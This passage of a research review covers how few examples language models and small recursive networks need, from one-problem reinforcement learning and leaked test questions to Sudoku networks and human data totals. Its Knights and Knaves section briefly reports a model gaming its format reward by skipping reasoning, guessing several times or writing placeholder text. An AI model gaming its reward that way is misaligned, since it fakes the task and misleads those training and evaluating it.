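The last row is the same small mathematics model after Alibaba's own further training. It started at 35.6%, almost exactly what the original version reached after training on one problem, and improved by only 1.5 points. Training on one problem seems to bring out roughly what ordinary further training brings out, and it added little after that training.

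### How much practice one example stands for

The phrase "one example" correctly describes the number of distinct problems but is very misleading about the amount of practice and earlier experience. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and eight solutions per copy, or 1,024 attempts. With the sail problem, the model began to produce gibberish after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts. The best result with the circle problem came at step 2,000, after about two million attempts. Wang and colleagues note that their method doesn't reduce the computation needed and may increase it.

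Choosing the problem also required data. The researchers first trained the model for 500 steps on all 1,209 problems, then ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied during training. The sail problem ranked first and the circle problem thirteenth.

The ranking mattered little. Of 14 problems tried one at a time, 12 raised MATH500 accuracy by at least 28 points. The problem ranked last of 1,209 raised it by 36. One of the two exceptions had a wrong answer in the dataset, and the other was too hard for the model to earn rewards on. Almost any problem would therefore work if the model could sometimes solve it.

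The way the researchers chose which copy of the model to report probably inflated the scores more. They saved a copy every 20 steps and reported the one with the best average on the six tests themselves. They did the same when training on 1,209 problems, so the comparison between one problem and many is fair. But someone without the test answers would not know when to stop training, and should expect somewhat lower scores in both cases.

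### Format, exploration and reasoning

Training on a single geometry problem improved the model in every branch of mathematics that MATH500 covers, including probability and number theory, which the problem contains no information about. Training on a number theory problem did not especially help with number theory. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model already had the reasoning ability and that the single problem brought it out. That is plausible, but much of what the training brought out was more mundane than reasoning.

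The tests require the final answer inside a marked box, but the original model produced one in only 60% of its MATH500 solutions. To measure how much this mattered, the researchers trained on the sail problem and rewarded the model for any answer the program could read, right or wrong. MATH500 accuracy rose to 65.4% and the six-test average to 29.2%. These increases are about four-fifths of the full gain on MATH500 and two-thirds of the full gain in the average.

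A likely problem with the original model is that it often failed to finish its solutions. About 40% of its MATH500 solutions trailed off into repetition, and a reward for any readable answer favours solutions that end. The model was not simply leaving correct answers outside the box, because a second language model that ignored the box judged 35.8% of the solutions correct, against 36.0% by the usual marking.

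Encouraging exploration with an entropy bonus, without any rewards, also raised MATH500 accuracy from 36.0% to 63.4% in 20 steps. Accuracy soon fell to zero because the bonus kept pushing the model towards random text. The peak was about as high as the one from rewarding readable answers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it came from the same correction of format.

Format and entropy do not explain all of the gain. Rewarding correct answers on the sail problem gave an average 5.8 points higher than rewarding readable ones. The content of the problem also mattered. Training on only its last step, the cube root of 2,048, gave an average of just 30.0%. The full problem requires the model to set up an equation and use it twice, which gives it more opportunity to practise a way of reasoning.

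The researchers also put the sail problem in the prompt, together with a solution that the model itself had written. Without any training, this raised the average of the model with 7 billion weights from 22.4% to 37.4%, compared with 40.2% after reinforcement learning. The smaller model reached 25.5% with the prompt and 35.0% with reinforcement learning. In the larger model, a single worked example in the prompt therefore produced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning achieved with over a million practice attempts. This fits the evidence from s1 that examples can bring out a way of working that the model already has.

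### Random rewards and leaked test questions

If training mostly brings out an ability the model already has, the rewards may not need to be correct. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026), Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models improved greatly on standard tests even when the rewards were random, depended only on format, or went to wrong answers. Wu and colleagues argued the same year that the models improved because they had seen the test questions during pretraining, and training of any kind made them better at recalling the answers.

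One way to check for such leaks is to give a model the first part of a test question and see whether it can write the rest from memory. When Yan and colleagues ran this check, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the later Qwen3-8B showed signs of having memorised test questions, while Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B did not.

Yan and colleagues then examined a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on misleading rewards. On MATH500, the model had become more confident of the correct answers but worse at predicting the text of the questions, as expected if training had strengthened a direct link from question to stored answer. On LiveMathBench, a test without leaked questions, its accuracy rose only marginally, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attributed the small gain to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. They could also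 raise or lower the model's dependence on leaked material by increasing or decreasing the activity of particular units in its middle layers.

This weakens the headline result of Wang and colleagues, because their model improved most on MATH500. One of their six tests, the 2025 AIME competition, took place after Alibaba had released the model, so its questions cannot have been in the pretraining text. Training on the circle problem raised accuracy on that test from 4.6% to 10.8% at best, or about two more problems out of 30. Training on all 1,209 problems raised it to 11.3%, so one problem still worked about as well as the full set, though both gains were small.

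Leaks can't explain everything, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided them by generating new arithmetic word problems. They used OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion weights whose developers published copies from many points in its training. They ran 500 steps of reinforcement learning from each copy, with either correct rewards or rewards decided by a coin toss.

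A copy from early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, gained less than one point of accuracy with either kind of reward. At the end of pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, the model solved only 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards then raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. At this stage the model had learned the arithmetic it needed but depended on correct rewards to use it.

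The pattern changed in mid-training, when the developers trained on selected, higher-quality text aimed at particular tasks. After 5 billion tokens of this text, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points. The gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across the twelve copies from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three copies. Random rewards therefore sometimes produce large improvements on fresh problems, but not reliably.

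Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so any improvement has to come from the model and the prompt. Mao and colleagues tested each. They trained two copies of the model, one from the end of pretraining and one from the start of mid-training, on identical solutions with identical random rewards. The later copy gained more whichever copy had written the solutions. On its own solutions, it gained 13.7 points, while the earlier copy gained 2.9. They also replaced the questions with meaningless tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

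These results come from the best runs, so they show what can happen rather than what usually does. The comparison of starting points is more useful for judging how many examples are needed. Two copies of the model each solved 3.5% of the problems before reinforcement learning. With the same correct rewards, the best run from one copy reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%, a difference in potential that their initial scores did not reveal.

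### A few decisions per solution

The experiments so far treat the trained model as a whole. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) asked in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* which of the trained model's choices account for its improvement. They trained Qwen3-4B in the ordinary way, on a large collection of competition problems rather than a single example. On 120 AIME problems, training raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

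They then generated solutions using both the original and the trained model. The original model supplied each token unless the two models differed on the most likely next token, in which case they used the trained model's. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, and the mixed solutions were correct 18.4% of the time, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

Some of the difference came from the first word. The trained model always began in nearly the same way, with "Alright", and making the original model begin with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Later token choices contributed more. Three-quarters of the tokens that the trained model supplied to 38 successful solutions were ordinary changes of wording, and about 2% were pauses or openings such as "Wait".

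Simple rules could not imitate these choices. When Zhang and colleagues forced the original model to write "Wait" at points where the trained model often did, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. Adding "Wait" had helped s1, but s1 already reasoned at length and received the word only at the end of a solution. The useful part of the training therefore seems to be learning when to stop and check.

This is consistent with the view that reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent without creating new ones. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 61.6% of the 120 problems at least once and the trained model solved 61.4%. Some of these successes may be luck, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The mixed solutions did better than either model, at 67.5%, which is hard to reconcile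 with the idea that training only repeats the original model's best solutions. Zhang and colleagues are careful not to claim that the trained model found solutions the original could not.

### One problem and the other sciences

It may also be unusually easy to bring out an existing ability in mathematics, because models read so much of it in pretraining. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on one problem helps in other subjects in *One Sample to Rule Them All*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a single problem for 140 steps. Each step used 128 copies of the problem and 16 solutions per copy, for a total of about 287,000 attempts. They compared this with training on MATH, which has about 8,000 problems, and on 1,389 MATH problems that earlier researchers had selected as the most useful for reinforcement learning.

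| Trained on | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Average over all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| The full MATH set | 37.2% | 12.8% | 10.0% | 31.4% | 19.5% |
| 1,389 selected problems | 38.0% | 11.6% | 11.8% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| One prealgebra problem | 38.0% | 17.4% | 12.2% | 51.7% | 29.2% |
| One artificial problem | 38.3% | 20.6% | 15.7% | 54.2% | 30.8% |

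Li and colleagues tried training on a single problem from each of seven branches of mathematics, and six of the seven gave a higher average score than the 1,389 selected problems. The algebra problem starts with a 100-sided polygon whose corners have x-coordinates that add up to 2009. Joining the midpoints of its sides makes a second polygon, and joining the midpoints of the second polygon's sides makes a third. The task is to find the sum of the x-coordinates of the third polygon's corners. Each midpoint's x-coordinate is half of one corner's plus half of the next's, so every corner contributes two halves and the total stays at 2009.

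Language models wrote the best single problem, which combines biology, chemistry and physics. It asks how many photons of violet light carry enough energy to separate the two strands of a piece of DNA with 11 base pairs. Eight of the pairs have three hydrogen bonds and three have two, for a total of 30. At 20 kilojoules per mole each, breaking them all takes 600 kilojoules per mole. A photon at the stated wavelength supplies about 299.3, so two photons supply 598.5 and fall just short. The correct answer is 3, but Li and colleagues trained the model to answer 2. The model still improved greatly, as it did with the sail problem, whose label was also slightly wrong.

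The gains outside mathematics are also easy to misread because the untrained model scored so low. Much of the material consists of multiple-choice questions, and in one group of subjects the model scored 0.0%, worse than guessing, so it must often have failed to give an answer in the required form. Putting the prealgebra problem in the prompt as an example, with no training, raised its biology score from 5.1% to 40.3% and its average over all subjects to 19.4%. A fair estimate of what training on one problem added in biology is therefore closer to 11 points than to 47.

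Training on that problem still beat the prompt in every subject, and it beat training on thousands of mathematics problems in most of them. Li and colleagues think problems that require a wide range of basic skills, above all in algebra, transfer best. Another possibility is that the larger sets made the model specialise in mathematics. They found signs of this during training, when the models trained on thousands of problems began to do worse in other subjects.

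### Knights and Knaves

Nearly all the evidence on reinforcement learning from a single problem concerns mathematics or science. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Knights and Knaves puzzles, which are closer to pure logic because they require only deduction. Everyone in these puzzles is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies.

In a two-person example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. An "if and only if" statement is true when its two halves are both true or both false.

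Suppose Zoey is a knight. Then she is telling the truth and Oliver is a knave. Both halves of Oliver's statement are false, because he is not a knight and she is not a knave, so the whole statement is true. But a knave cannot say anything true, so Zoey must be a knave. Her statement is then a lie, which makes Oliver a knight. Both halves of his statement are now true, so the whole statement is true, which is consistent with his being a knight. Assuming something, deriving a contradiction and rejecting the assumption is one of the forms of proof that earlier models could not produce without seeing an example.

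Xie and colleagues used a program to generate fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 3,600 steps of eight puzzles each, so it saw each puzzle about six times. The model earned 2 points for a fully correct answer and lost 1.5 for a wrong one. It also gained a point for putting its reasoning and answer in separate marked places, and lost a point if it didn't. The researchers had to tighten this rule repeatedly because the model found ways around it, such as skipping the reasoning, guessing several times, or writing a phrase like "thinking process here" in place of the reasoning.

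They also tested puzzles with two or eight people, numbers that had not occurred in training. The last row gives the chance of guessing everyone's type correctly.

| People in the puzzle | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 40% | 25% | 11% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| After training | 99% | 99% | 94% | 92% | 91% | 80% | 67% |
| Guessing | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

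The rise from 1% to 67% on eight-person puzzles is good evidence that the model's skill transferred to larger puzzles than it was trained on. A statistical shortcut would have to identify one assignment out of 256, and the model's accuracy fell gradually with puzzle size instead of collapsing beyond the training range. At the time, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 83% on these puzzles. After about 1,000 steps, the trained model's solutions had grown from around 500 tokens to around 2,000, and it had begun to test alternatives and check its conclusions against each person's statement.

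The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the same puzzles. For the fine-tuning they collected the model's own correct solutions and kept the shortest for each puzzle. They then made small changes to the training puzzles, such as altering one person's statement or swapping the order of the statements, and counted how many the model could still solve. Their measure of memorisation is

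accuracy on the training puzzles × share of those successes lost after the change

The memorisation score multiplies the share of training puzzles a model solves by the share of those it fails after a small change, so a model that solves 90% and then fails a third of them scores 0.3. With fine-tuning, this score rose quickly while accuracy on new puzzles improved only slightly. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on new puzzles rose much further and the score hardly changed. The result favours reinforcement learning, although training on the shortest solutions may have put fine-tuning at a disadvantage by leaving out the long checks that the reinforcement learning model learned to write.

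Xie and colleagues also report that training on the puzzles alone improved the model's accuracy on maths competitions, by 125% on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and by 38% on problems from the easier AMC from 2022 and 2023. These are relative increases, so a gain of 125% would take a model from 8% to 18%. The contests are older than the model, which belongs to the family that Yan and colleagues and others suspect of having memorised test questions. The researchers also had no control group that trained on format alone. Some of the improvement may come from learning to reason at length, which would help with any hard problem, and some from recalling answers or finishing solutions properly, but the experiment can't separate these effects.

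Five thousand puzzles is a small training set for a language model, but it is two hundred times as many as the Sudoku participants practised on. A program can easily generate more, so the researchers had little reason to use fewer. Nasvytis and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to small sets of logic-grid puzzles, but only as a comparison for their written advice. None of these groups trained a model on one Knights and Knaves puzzle for a million attempts and then tested it on larger puzzles and on syllogisms. That experiment would show whether the results with the circle and sail problems extend to deduction.

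## How much earlier experience lies behind learning from few examples

Most of the models described so far were trained on billions or trillions of words of text before their first training problem. One way to find out how much that text contributes is to train a model without it. In 2025, researchers began training small networks from random weights on about 1,000 puzzles and no text, and the best of these now solve nearly all new Sudokus of a very hard kind.

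### Small networks that run many times

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a network that sends a puzzle through the same layers many times rather than just once like an ordinary network. This lets a small set of weights carry out a long computation.

HRM has 27 million weights, divided between a fast module and a slow one. Each module keeps a state, which is a list of numbers for every cell of the puzzle. In each round, the fast module updates its state twice, the slow module uses the result to update its state once, and then both do this again. The program then reads an answer from the slow module's state. The next round starts from the states the last one produced, and a puzzle can go through 16 rounds.

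After every round of training, the program compares the answer with the correct solution and adjusts the weights, so the network practises improving unfinished answers. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a similar network trained without this step memorised its Sudokus and did badly on new ones.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, got better results from a simpler design, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which is a single two-layer network with 5 to 7 million weights. It keeps two states, one for its current answer and one for the reasoning behind that answer. The network updates the reasoning six times and the answer once, and repeats this cycle three times per round. Over 16 rounds, it applies the same two layers 336 times, so a puzzle passes through 672 layers in total. A four-layer version solved fewer new Sudokus (79.5% against 87.4%), probably because a larger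 network memorises a small training set more easily.

Both papers use the same tests. Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles and 422,786 test puzzles. Its puzzles are hard enough that a good solving program has to guess and backtrack an average of 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 times for a recent set of handmade puzzles. In the maze test, the network must mark the shortest path through a 30 × 30 grid. The other two tests are versions of Chollet's ARC.

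The table gives the results. It includes an ordinary network of HRM's size that Wang and colleagues trained on the same puzzles, and InfiLoop, a successor to TRM that Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*.

| Network | Weights | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 27 million | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
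| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 5 to 7 million | 87.4% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| InfiLoop | 7 million | 97.9% | 87.4% | 49.1% | 13.6% |

This is good evidence that a network can learn a hard kind of deduction without reading text. Other researchers have reproduced TRM's Sudoku score fairly closely. *Resample the Answer* (2026), for example, reports 86.5% from a new training run.

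The HRM paper's summary is easy to misread, though, because it mentions 1,000 training samples and nearly perfect performance on complex Sudokus, which come from different experiments. HRM reached nearly perfect accuracy after training on 3.8 million puzzles, and 55% after training on 1,000. Wang and colleagues also report that language models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved none of the Sudokus or mazes, but those models are well out of date.

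### A thousand puzzles and a million copies

The figure of 1,000 is the number of distinct Sudokus. The training program also makes 1,000 altered copies of each one by relabelling the digits and rearranging rows and columns in ways that keep the puzzle valid. The network trains repeatedly on the resulting million or so examples. For *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), Glass, Zhang and Swoboda made 65,104 weight updates with 768 puzzles in each, which is 50 million puzzles counting repeats, or 50,000 for each original. Nam and McClelland's network needed about a thirtieth as much training per puzzle, but it learned only a single deduction.

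Relabelled copies of Sudoku puzzles contain information that the originals don't. A thousand grids give little indication that 3s and 8s are interchangeable, but a network can hardly fit a thousand relabelled versions of each grid without treating all digits alike. Nam and McClelland built the same fact into their network by sharing its weights across digits. In both cases, a person who understood Sudoku supplied the knowledge, which eliminates many candidate rules before training starts.

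The mazes show what happens when that person makes a mistake. A maze can have several equally short paths, and the test accepts only the one that a particular search program would choose. TRM's code made extra mazes by turning or flipping each maze together with its path, but the search program might have chosen a different path in the new maze. Glass and colleagues found that these copies reduced TRM's accuracy from 84.6% to 11.7%. When they instead gave each copy the path the search program would choose, TRM reached 94.5%.

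Even correct copies do not fully replace distinct puzzles. The network in *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) reached 96.6% after training on 5,000 Sudokus with 200 copies of each, a million examples in total. Glass and colleagues trained the same network on 1,000 Sudokus with 1,000 copies of each, also a million examples. It peaked at 73.6% and fell to 14.7% by the end of training, although it had learned to solve almost all of its training puzzles.

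A network's design affects how many distinct puzzles it needs. Glass and colleagues' own network, which has one state instead of two, scored 91.2% after training on the standard 1,000 Sudokus. It reached 96.7% when it ran for 64 rounds on each test puzzle instead of 16.

### Failing a Sudoku with one empty cell

High accuracy on very hard Sudokus does not guarantee success on easy ones. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, erased a single row or cell from completed grids. HRM sometimes failed to fill in the one missing digit, and sometimes found the right answer and then changed it. It stayed stable on only about 75% of these easy puzzles.

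HRM had trained only on very hard puzzles, so Ren and Liu added copies of those puzzles with some of the missing digits filled in. This eliminated the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on hard ones from 54.5% to 59.9%. Bertolazzi and colleagues similarly found that language models did worse on short proofs after training on long ones.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM appears to be guessing instead of reasoning. On a hard puzzle, its error usually stays level for many rounds and then drops to zero in a single round. This is weak evidence by itself, because hard Sudokus call for trial and error, and the program that measured their difficulty also guesses. HRM's failures on easy puzzles are stronger evidence, because a learner that had grasped the rule that each row contains every digit once would not need special practice to fill in the last empty cell.

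A version of TRM showed a related fault. It kept changing its state after solving a puzzle, and lost 19.7% of its correct solutions within 36 further updates. TRM replaces its state completely at each update, whereas InfiLoop moves its state part of the way towards the new one and learns how far to move in each situation. InfiLoop takes a large step when an update completes the solution and barely moves afterwards, and it kept every correct solution over the same number of updates.

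### Two or three examples of an ARC task

ARC comes closer to testing whether a learner can pick up a rule from a few examples, because each task usually shows only two or three solved pairs of grids. HRM and TRM train on each pair as a separate puzzle, with a code that identifies its task, and must learn during training which rule goes with each code. A language model given examples in a prompt instead reads them together and then answers. The training set for HRM and TRM therefore includes the solved pairs from the test tasks, but not the test answers.

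In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, the ARC Prize Foundation examined where HRM's score came from. On hidden tasks, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation then changed one part of the system at a time and tested each version on the public tasks, where HRM had scored 41%.

- **Two modules.** An ordinary network of the same size, trained with the same repeated rounds, came within about 5 points of HRM, so the fast and slow modules contributed little.
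- **Repeated rounds.** Training with two rounds instead of one added 13 points, and training with eight rounds doubled the score.
- **Copies.** Making 300 copies of each task worked nearly as well as making 1,000, and making 30 came within 4% of the best result.
- **Other tasks.** Training only on the solved pairs from the 400 test tasks, without the 560 other tasks, still gave 31%.

About three-quarters of the score therefore came from fitting the weights to the test tasks' own examples, and the rest came from experience with other tasks. However, some of the 31% may reflect what the test tasks have in common.

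TRM depends on the task codes in the same way. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, replaced the correct code with a blank or random one, and TRM's score fell from 40% to zero. They suggest that the network uses the code to retrieve a procedure for the task. At test time, TRM also answers 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and takes the most common answer, which raised its score from 29.25% to 40%.

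These networks learned something from two or three examples per task, but only through long training on many copies of those examples. A new task requires more training, which has to change the network's main weights as well as its representation of the task codes, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025). An adult or a pretrained language model can try a new ARC task immediately.

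### Logic before text

If a network can learn one kind of reasoning without text, early practice in logic might help it learn from text later. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) tested this in *Logic Before Language*. They collected 247 rules of inference, including modus ponens, syllogisms and rules for "all" and "there exists". A program then built proofs by working backwards from a conclusion. To prove "Q or P", for instance, it might choose the premises "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F", and then look for premises that would prove each of those.

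The network read the premises, the goal and the steps so far, and had to write the next step. After 2.5 billion tokens of this training, the researchers threw away the parts of the network that represented individual symbols and kept the rest. They then trained the network on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The complete model had 254 million weights, which is small for a language model.

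| Practice before text | Average accuracy on 17 language tasks |
|---|---|
| Proofs | 87.4% |
| Nested brackets | 80.3% |
| None | 77.3% |
| Sorting and combining sets | 76.8% |

The tasks included word forms and reading comprehension. Since the other kinds of practice used about the same number of tokens, the advantage seems to come from something about proofs rather than from orderly symbols in general. But the researchers trained only one full-length model in each condition. They also kept only tasks on which at least one model with symbolic practice reached 80%, which may have favoured such models.

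Cheng and colleagues also report that the model trained on proofs reached 80% accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of text, which would save about 14 tokens of text for each token of logic. The exact figure is hard to interpret because the model without prior practice on proofs finished short of 80%, at 77.3%. The advantage in predicting ordinary text was under 1%.

The researchers did not test reasoning in ordinary language, so the experiment does not show whether proofs would reduce the number of syllogisms a model needs later. It does show that the kind of early experience matters as well as the amount. Even so, the reported saving of 36 billion tokens is about 180 times the amount of language one person takes in while growing up, by the estimate that follows.

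### Two hundred million tokens and a hundred trillion

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that people hear and read about 200 million tokens by the age of 18. Patel assumes about 2,000 words an hour for 16 waking hours a day, which makes 11.7 million words a year and about 210 million in 18 years. (A word is often slightly more than one token, but this makes little difference here.) Patel puts the training data of a leading model at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

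The essay puts the gap at close to a million-fold, and others have repeated the figure. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the adult's 200 million, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. A million-fold gap needs 200 trillion tokens, which is towards the upper end of Patel's range. The table compares several totals with the adult's 200 million.

| Learner | Language taken in | Compared with an adult |
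|---|---|---|
| Toddler who is starting to speak in sentences | 10 to 30 million words | 0.05 to 0.15 times |
| Young adult | 200 million tokens | 1 |
| Most language models around 2023 | 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens | 25 to 7,500 times |
| Leading model in 2026 | 10 to 100 trillion tokens | 50,000 to 500,000 times |

The toddler's figure comes from the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank, whom Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*. Frank added that training GPT-2 on 30 million words produces "a nonsense generator". This supports the view that children learn language from far fewer words than this kind of network needs. However, it is an interview remark about a 2019 design, and it concerns speaking in sentences, not reasoning.

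*AI Learning Efficiency* goes further and argues that the approach behind current language models cannot work with mere millions of tokens, and that any method that succeeds with so little will either start from a model trained on more data or use different techniques. HRM and TRM did the latter, learning their puzzles from a small number of distinct examples with an unusual design. But learning a language involves far more than learning Sudoku, which has one fixed set of rules.

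Results from Cheng and colleagues are also consistent with a large gap between models and people. Their models reached about 80% on a test of English grammar after 10 to 25 billion tokens, or 50 to 125 times an adult's total. Nobody designed that training to use as little text as possible, so this is not the minimum needed. The totals also don't show how much of the language involves reasoning. A person who hears "if" and "all" every day and a model that reads logic textbooks may get very different amounts of relevant practice from the same number of tokens.

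### Whether pretraining counts as childhood

One response to comparing totals is that pretraining takes the place of evolution and childhood, so a fair comparison starts with a pretrained model and an adult. The LessWrong essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that people are "fine-tuned" on driving in 30 hours, after about two decades of pretraining. A commenter in the June 2026 Hacker News discussion *The sample efficiency black hole* argues that in-context learning is the direct equivalent of human learning, since a model can work from a few examples in its prompt or even one.

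Several experiments support the view that learning from few examples relies on earlier experience. School mathematics predicted success in the Sudoku experiment, which suggests that this is true of people too. Mao and colleagues found that the same reinforcement learning helped a model far more late in pretraining than early. On ARC-AGI-3, the best models now learn unfamiliar games in as few actions as people do.

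Patel replies that evolution cannot have done what pretraining does, because the genome is too small. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome is actually even smaller, about 0.75 gigabytes, since it has three billion letters at two bits each. This is a strong argument against inherited weights, but a learner can also inherit a useful structure, which takes much less space. For example, the simple decision to share weights across digits greatly reduced the number of puzzles Nam and McClelland's network needed. Patel similarly suggests that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, while the learning itself happens within a lifetime.

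People also take in far more than words. Patel estimates that counting the other senses would raise a person's total by adulthood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total is 100 billion, a model that reads 10 to 100 trillion tokens has only 100 to 1,000 times as much data. Patel doubts that sensory data explains human efficiency, since blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as others. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes the same objection, although it holds that deaf or blind people do much worse on language tasks. The objection shows that neither sight nor hearing is essential, but not that a learner could do without all the senses, because a person who cannot see still has touch, movement and other people to learn from.

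Another difference is that children can choose what to explore and what to ask. In theory, this could make learning efficient enough to explain the entire gap, but *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* objects that what children choose to explore doesn't seem especially informative. Adults did benefit, at least on a small scale, from running their own tests on the machine and the nexioms instead of watching someone else's.

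Teaching may matter as much. The Sudoku participants received an explanation of each mistake, whereas the text a model reads in pretraining does not depend on its errors. Two hundred million tokens that include answers to a child's own questions could therefore help learning more than the same number of tokens from the web, though nobody in these debates has estimated how much more.

Size is the remaining explanation. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, and Patel puts leading models at about 5 trillion weights. Larger networks learn more from the same data, so perhaps models are simply still too small. Patel tests this with a formula from DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, which predicts a model's loss on text from its size and its data:

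loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides a fixed computing budget optimally between N and D, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss. The developer could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

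Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different curve. The calculation is correct, and it makes size alone an unlikely explanation for a gap of 50,000. But the formula describes the loss on ordinary text for networks trained in one particular way. It does not predict how many examples a pretrained model needs to learn a new kind of logic, which is the number that matters if pretraining is treated as the equivalent of childhood.

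### The cost of each further skill

Patel's strongest argument is that even if pretraining makes up for evolution and childhood, leaving a model comparable to an educated adult, the model should then need little training for each further skill. A person who has finished school does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill they want a model to have. Patel adds that a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained with reinforcement learning attempts it hundreds or thousands of times.

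The number of experts reflects how much companies buy, which may be much more than a model needs. A company that wants a model to be reliable across many variations of a task has reason to buy more examples than it takes to teach the task's basic form. Some experiments also suggest that a model may need fewer examples. Written advice from five problems made a model much better at logic-grid puzzles, and 1,000 worked solutions changed how s1's starting model approached mathematics.

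Patel's claim about practice is better supported. The experiments that used only one or five problems relied on thousands or millions of attempts. Some skills were also not learned even after many distinct examples. For instance, Llama-3.2-3B did not learn to build countermodels, although it is a small model and o3 rarely failed at the same skill. The evidence therefore supports a large gap between models and people in the amount of practice, while the gap in the number of distinct examples varies with the model and the skill.

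Another reply is that the amount of training data hardly matters, because a company trains a model once and uses it many times. Patel also makes this point. A model can read every public program before it starts work as a programmer, which no person could live long enough to do, and the company can spread that training over billions of sessions. Over a billion sessions, 100 trillion training tokens come to 100,000 tokens per session.

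This is a good argument that inefficient learning is worth paying for, but it doesn't make the learning efficient, and it depends on knowing in advance which skills people will want. If a job regularly presents unfamiliar problems, a worker has to learn while doing it, and how efficiently they learn each new skill matters again. Patel expects software engineering to be such a job.

### Measurements that could settle the dispute

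The most direct test would give educated adults and pretrained models the same examples of an invented logic, with rules that appear in no textbook. It would count distinct examples and attempts separately, then test new content, longer chains of reasoning and new forms. A model's accuracy should rise about as quickly as an adult's if pretraining prepares it the way childhood prepares a person, and much more slowly if Patel is right.

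The model would need to learn the logic from examples in its prompt and, separately, through changes to its weights. A later test without the examples would measure what each learner had kept, as Schalk and colleagues did with students after a week. In-context learning might match people on the first test but leave nothing for the second. Both sides would then be partly right, since models would learn quickly within a conversation but slowly when the learning has to last.

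Teaching ten invented logics in a row would show how many examples a learner needs for each new one. An adult who had learned nine of them would probably need fewer examples for the tenth. A model that needed just as many would lack something that people get from experience, however much text it had been trained on. The same method would work for TRM, by counting how many example mazes it needs after it has learned Sudoku.

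Researchers could also vary the earlier experience itself by stopping pretraining at 200 million tokens, two billion, 20 billion and so on, and measuring how many examples each version needs to learn the same new rule. In a separate experiment, they could keep the number of words at a child's total and add images, the chance to act, and explanations of mistakes, one at a time. A large improvement from any of these would show that token counts leave out much of what makes human experience useful.

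Finally, experimenters can stop people's prior knowledge from helping them. They could keep a puzzle's logic the same but, for example, make its objects behave in ways people don't expect. If adults then needed as many examples as a network trained from scratch, most of their usual advantage would come from what they already knew. If they still needed far fewer, they would also have a better way of learning.
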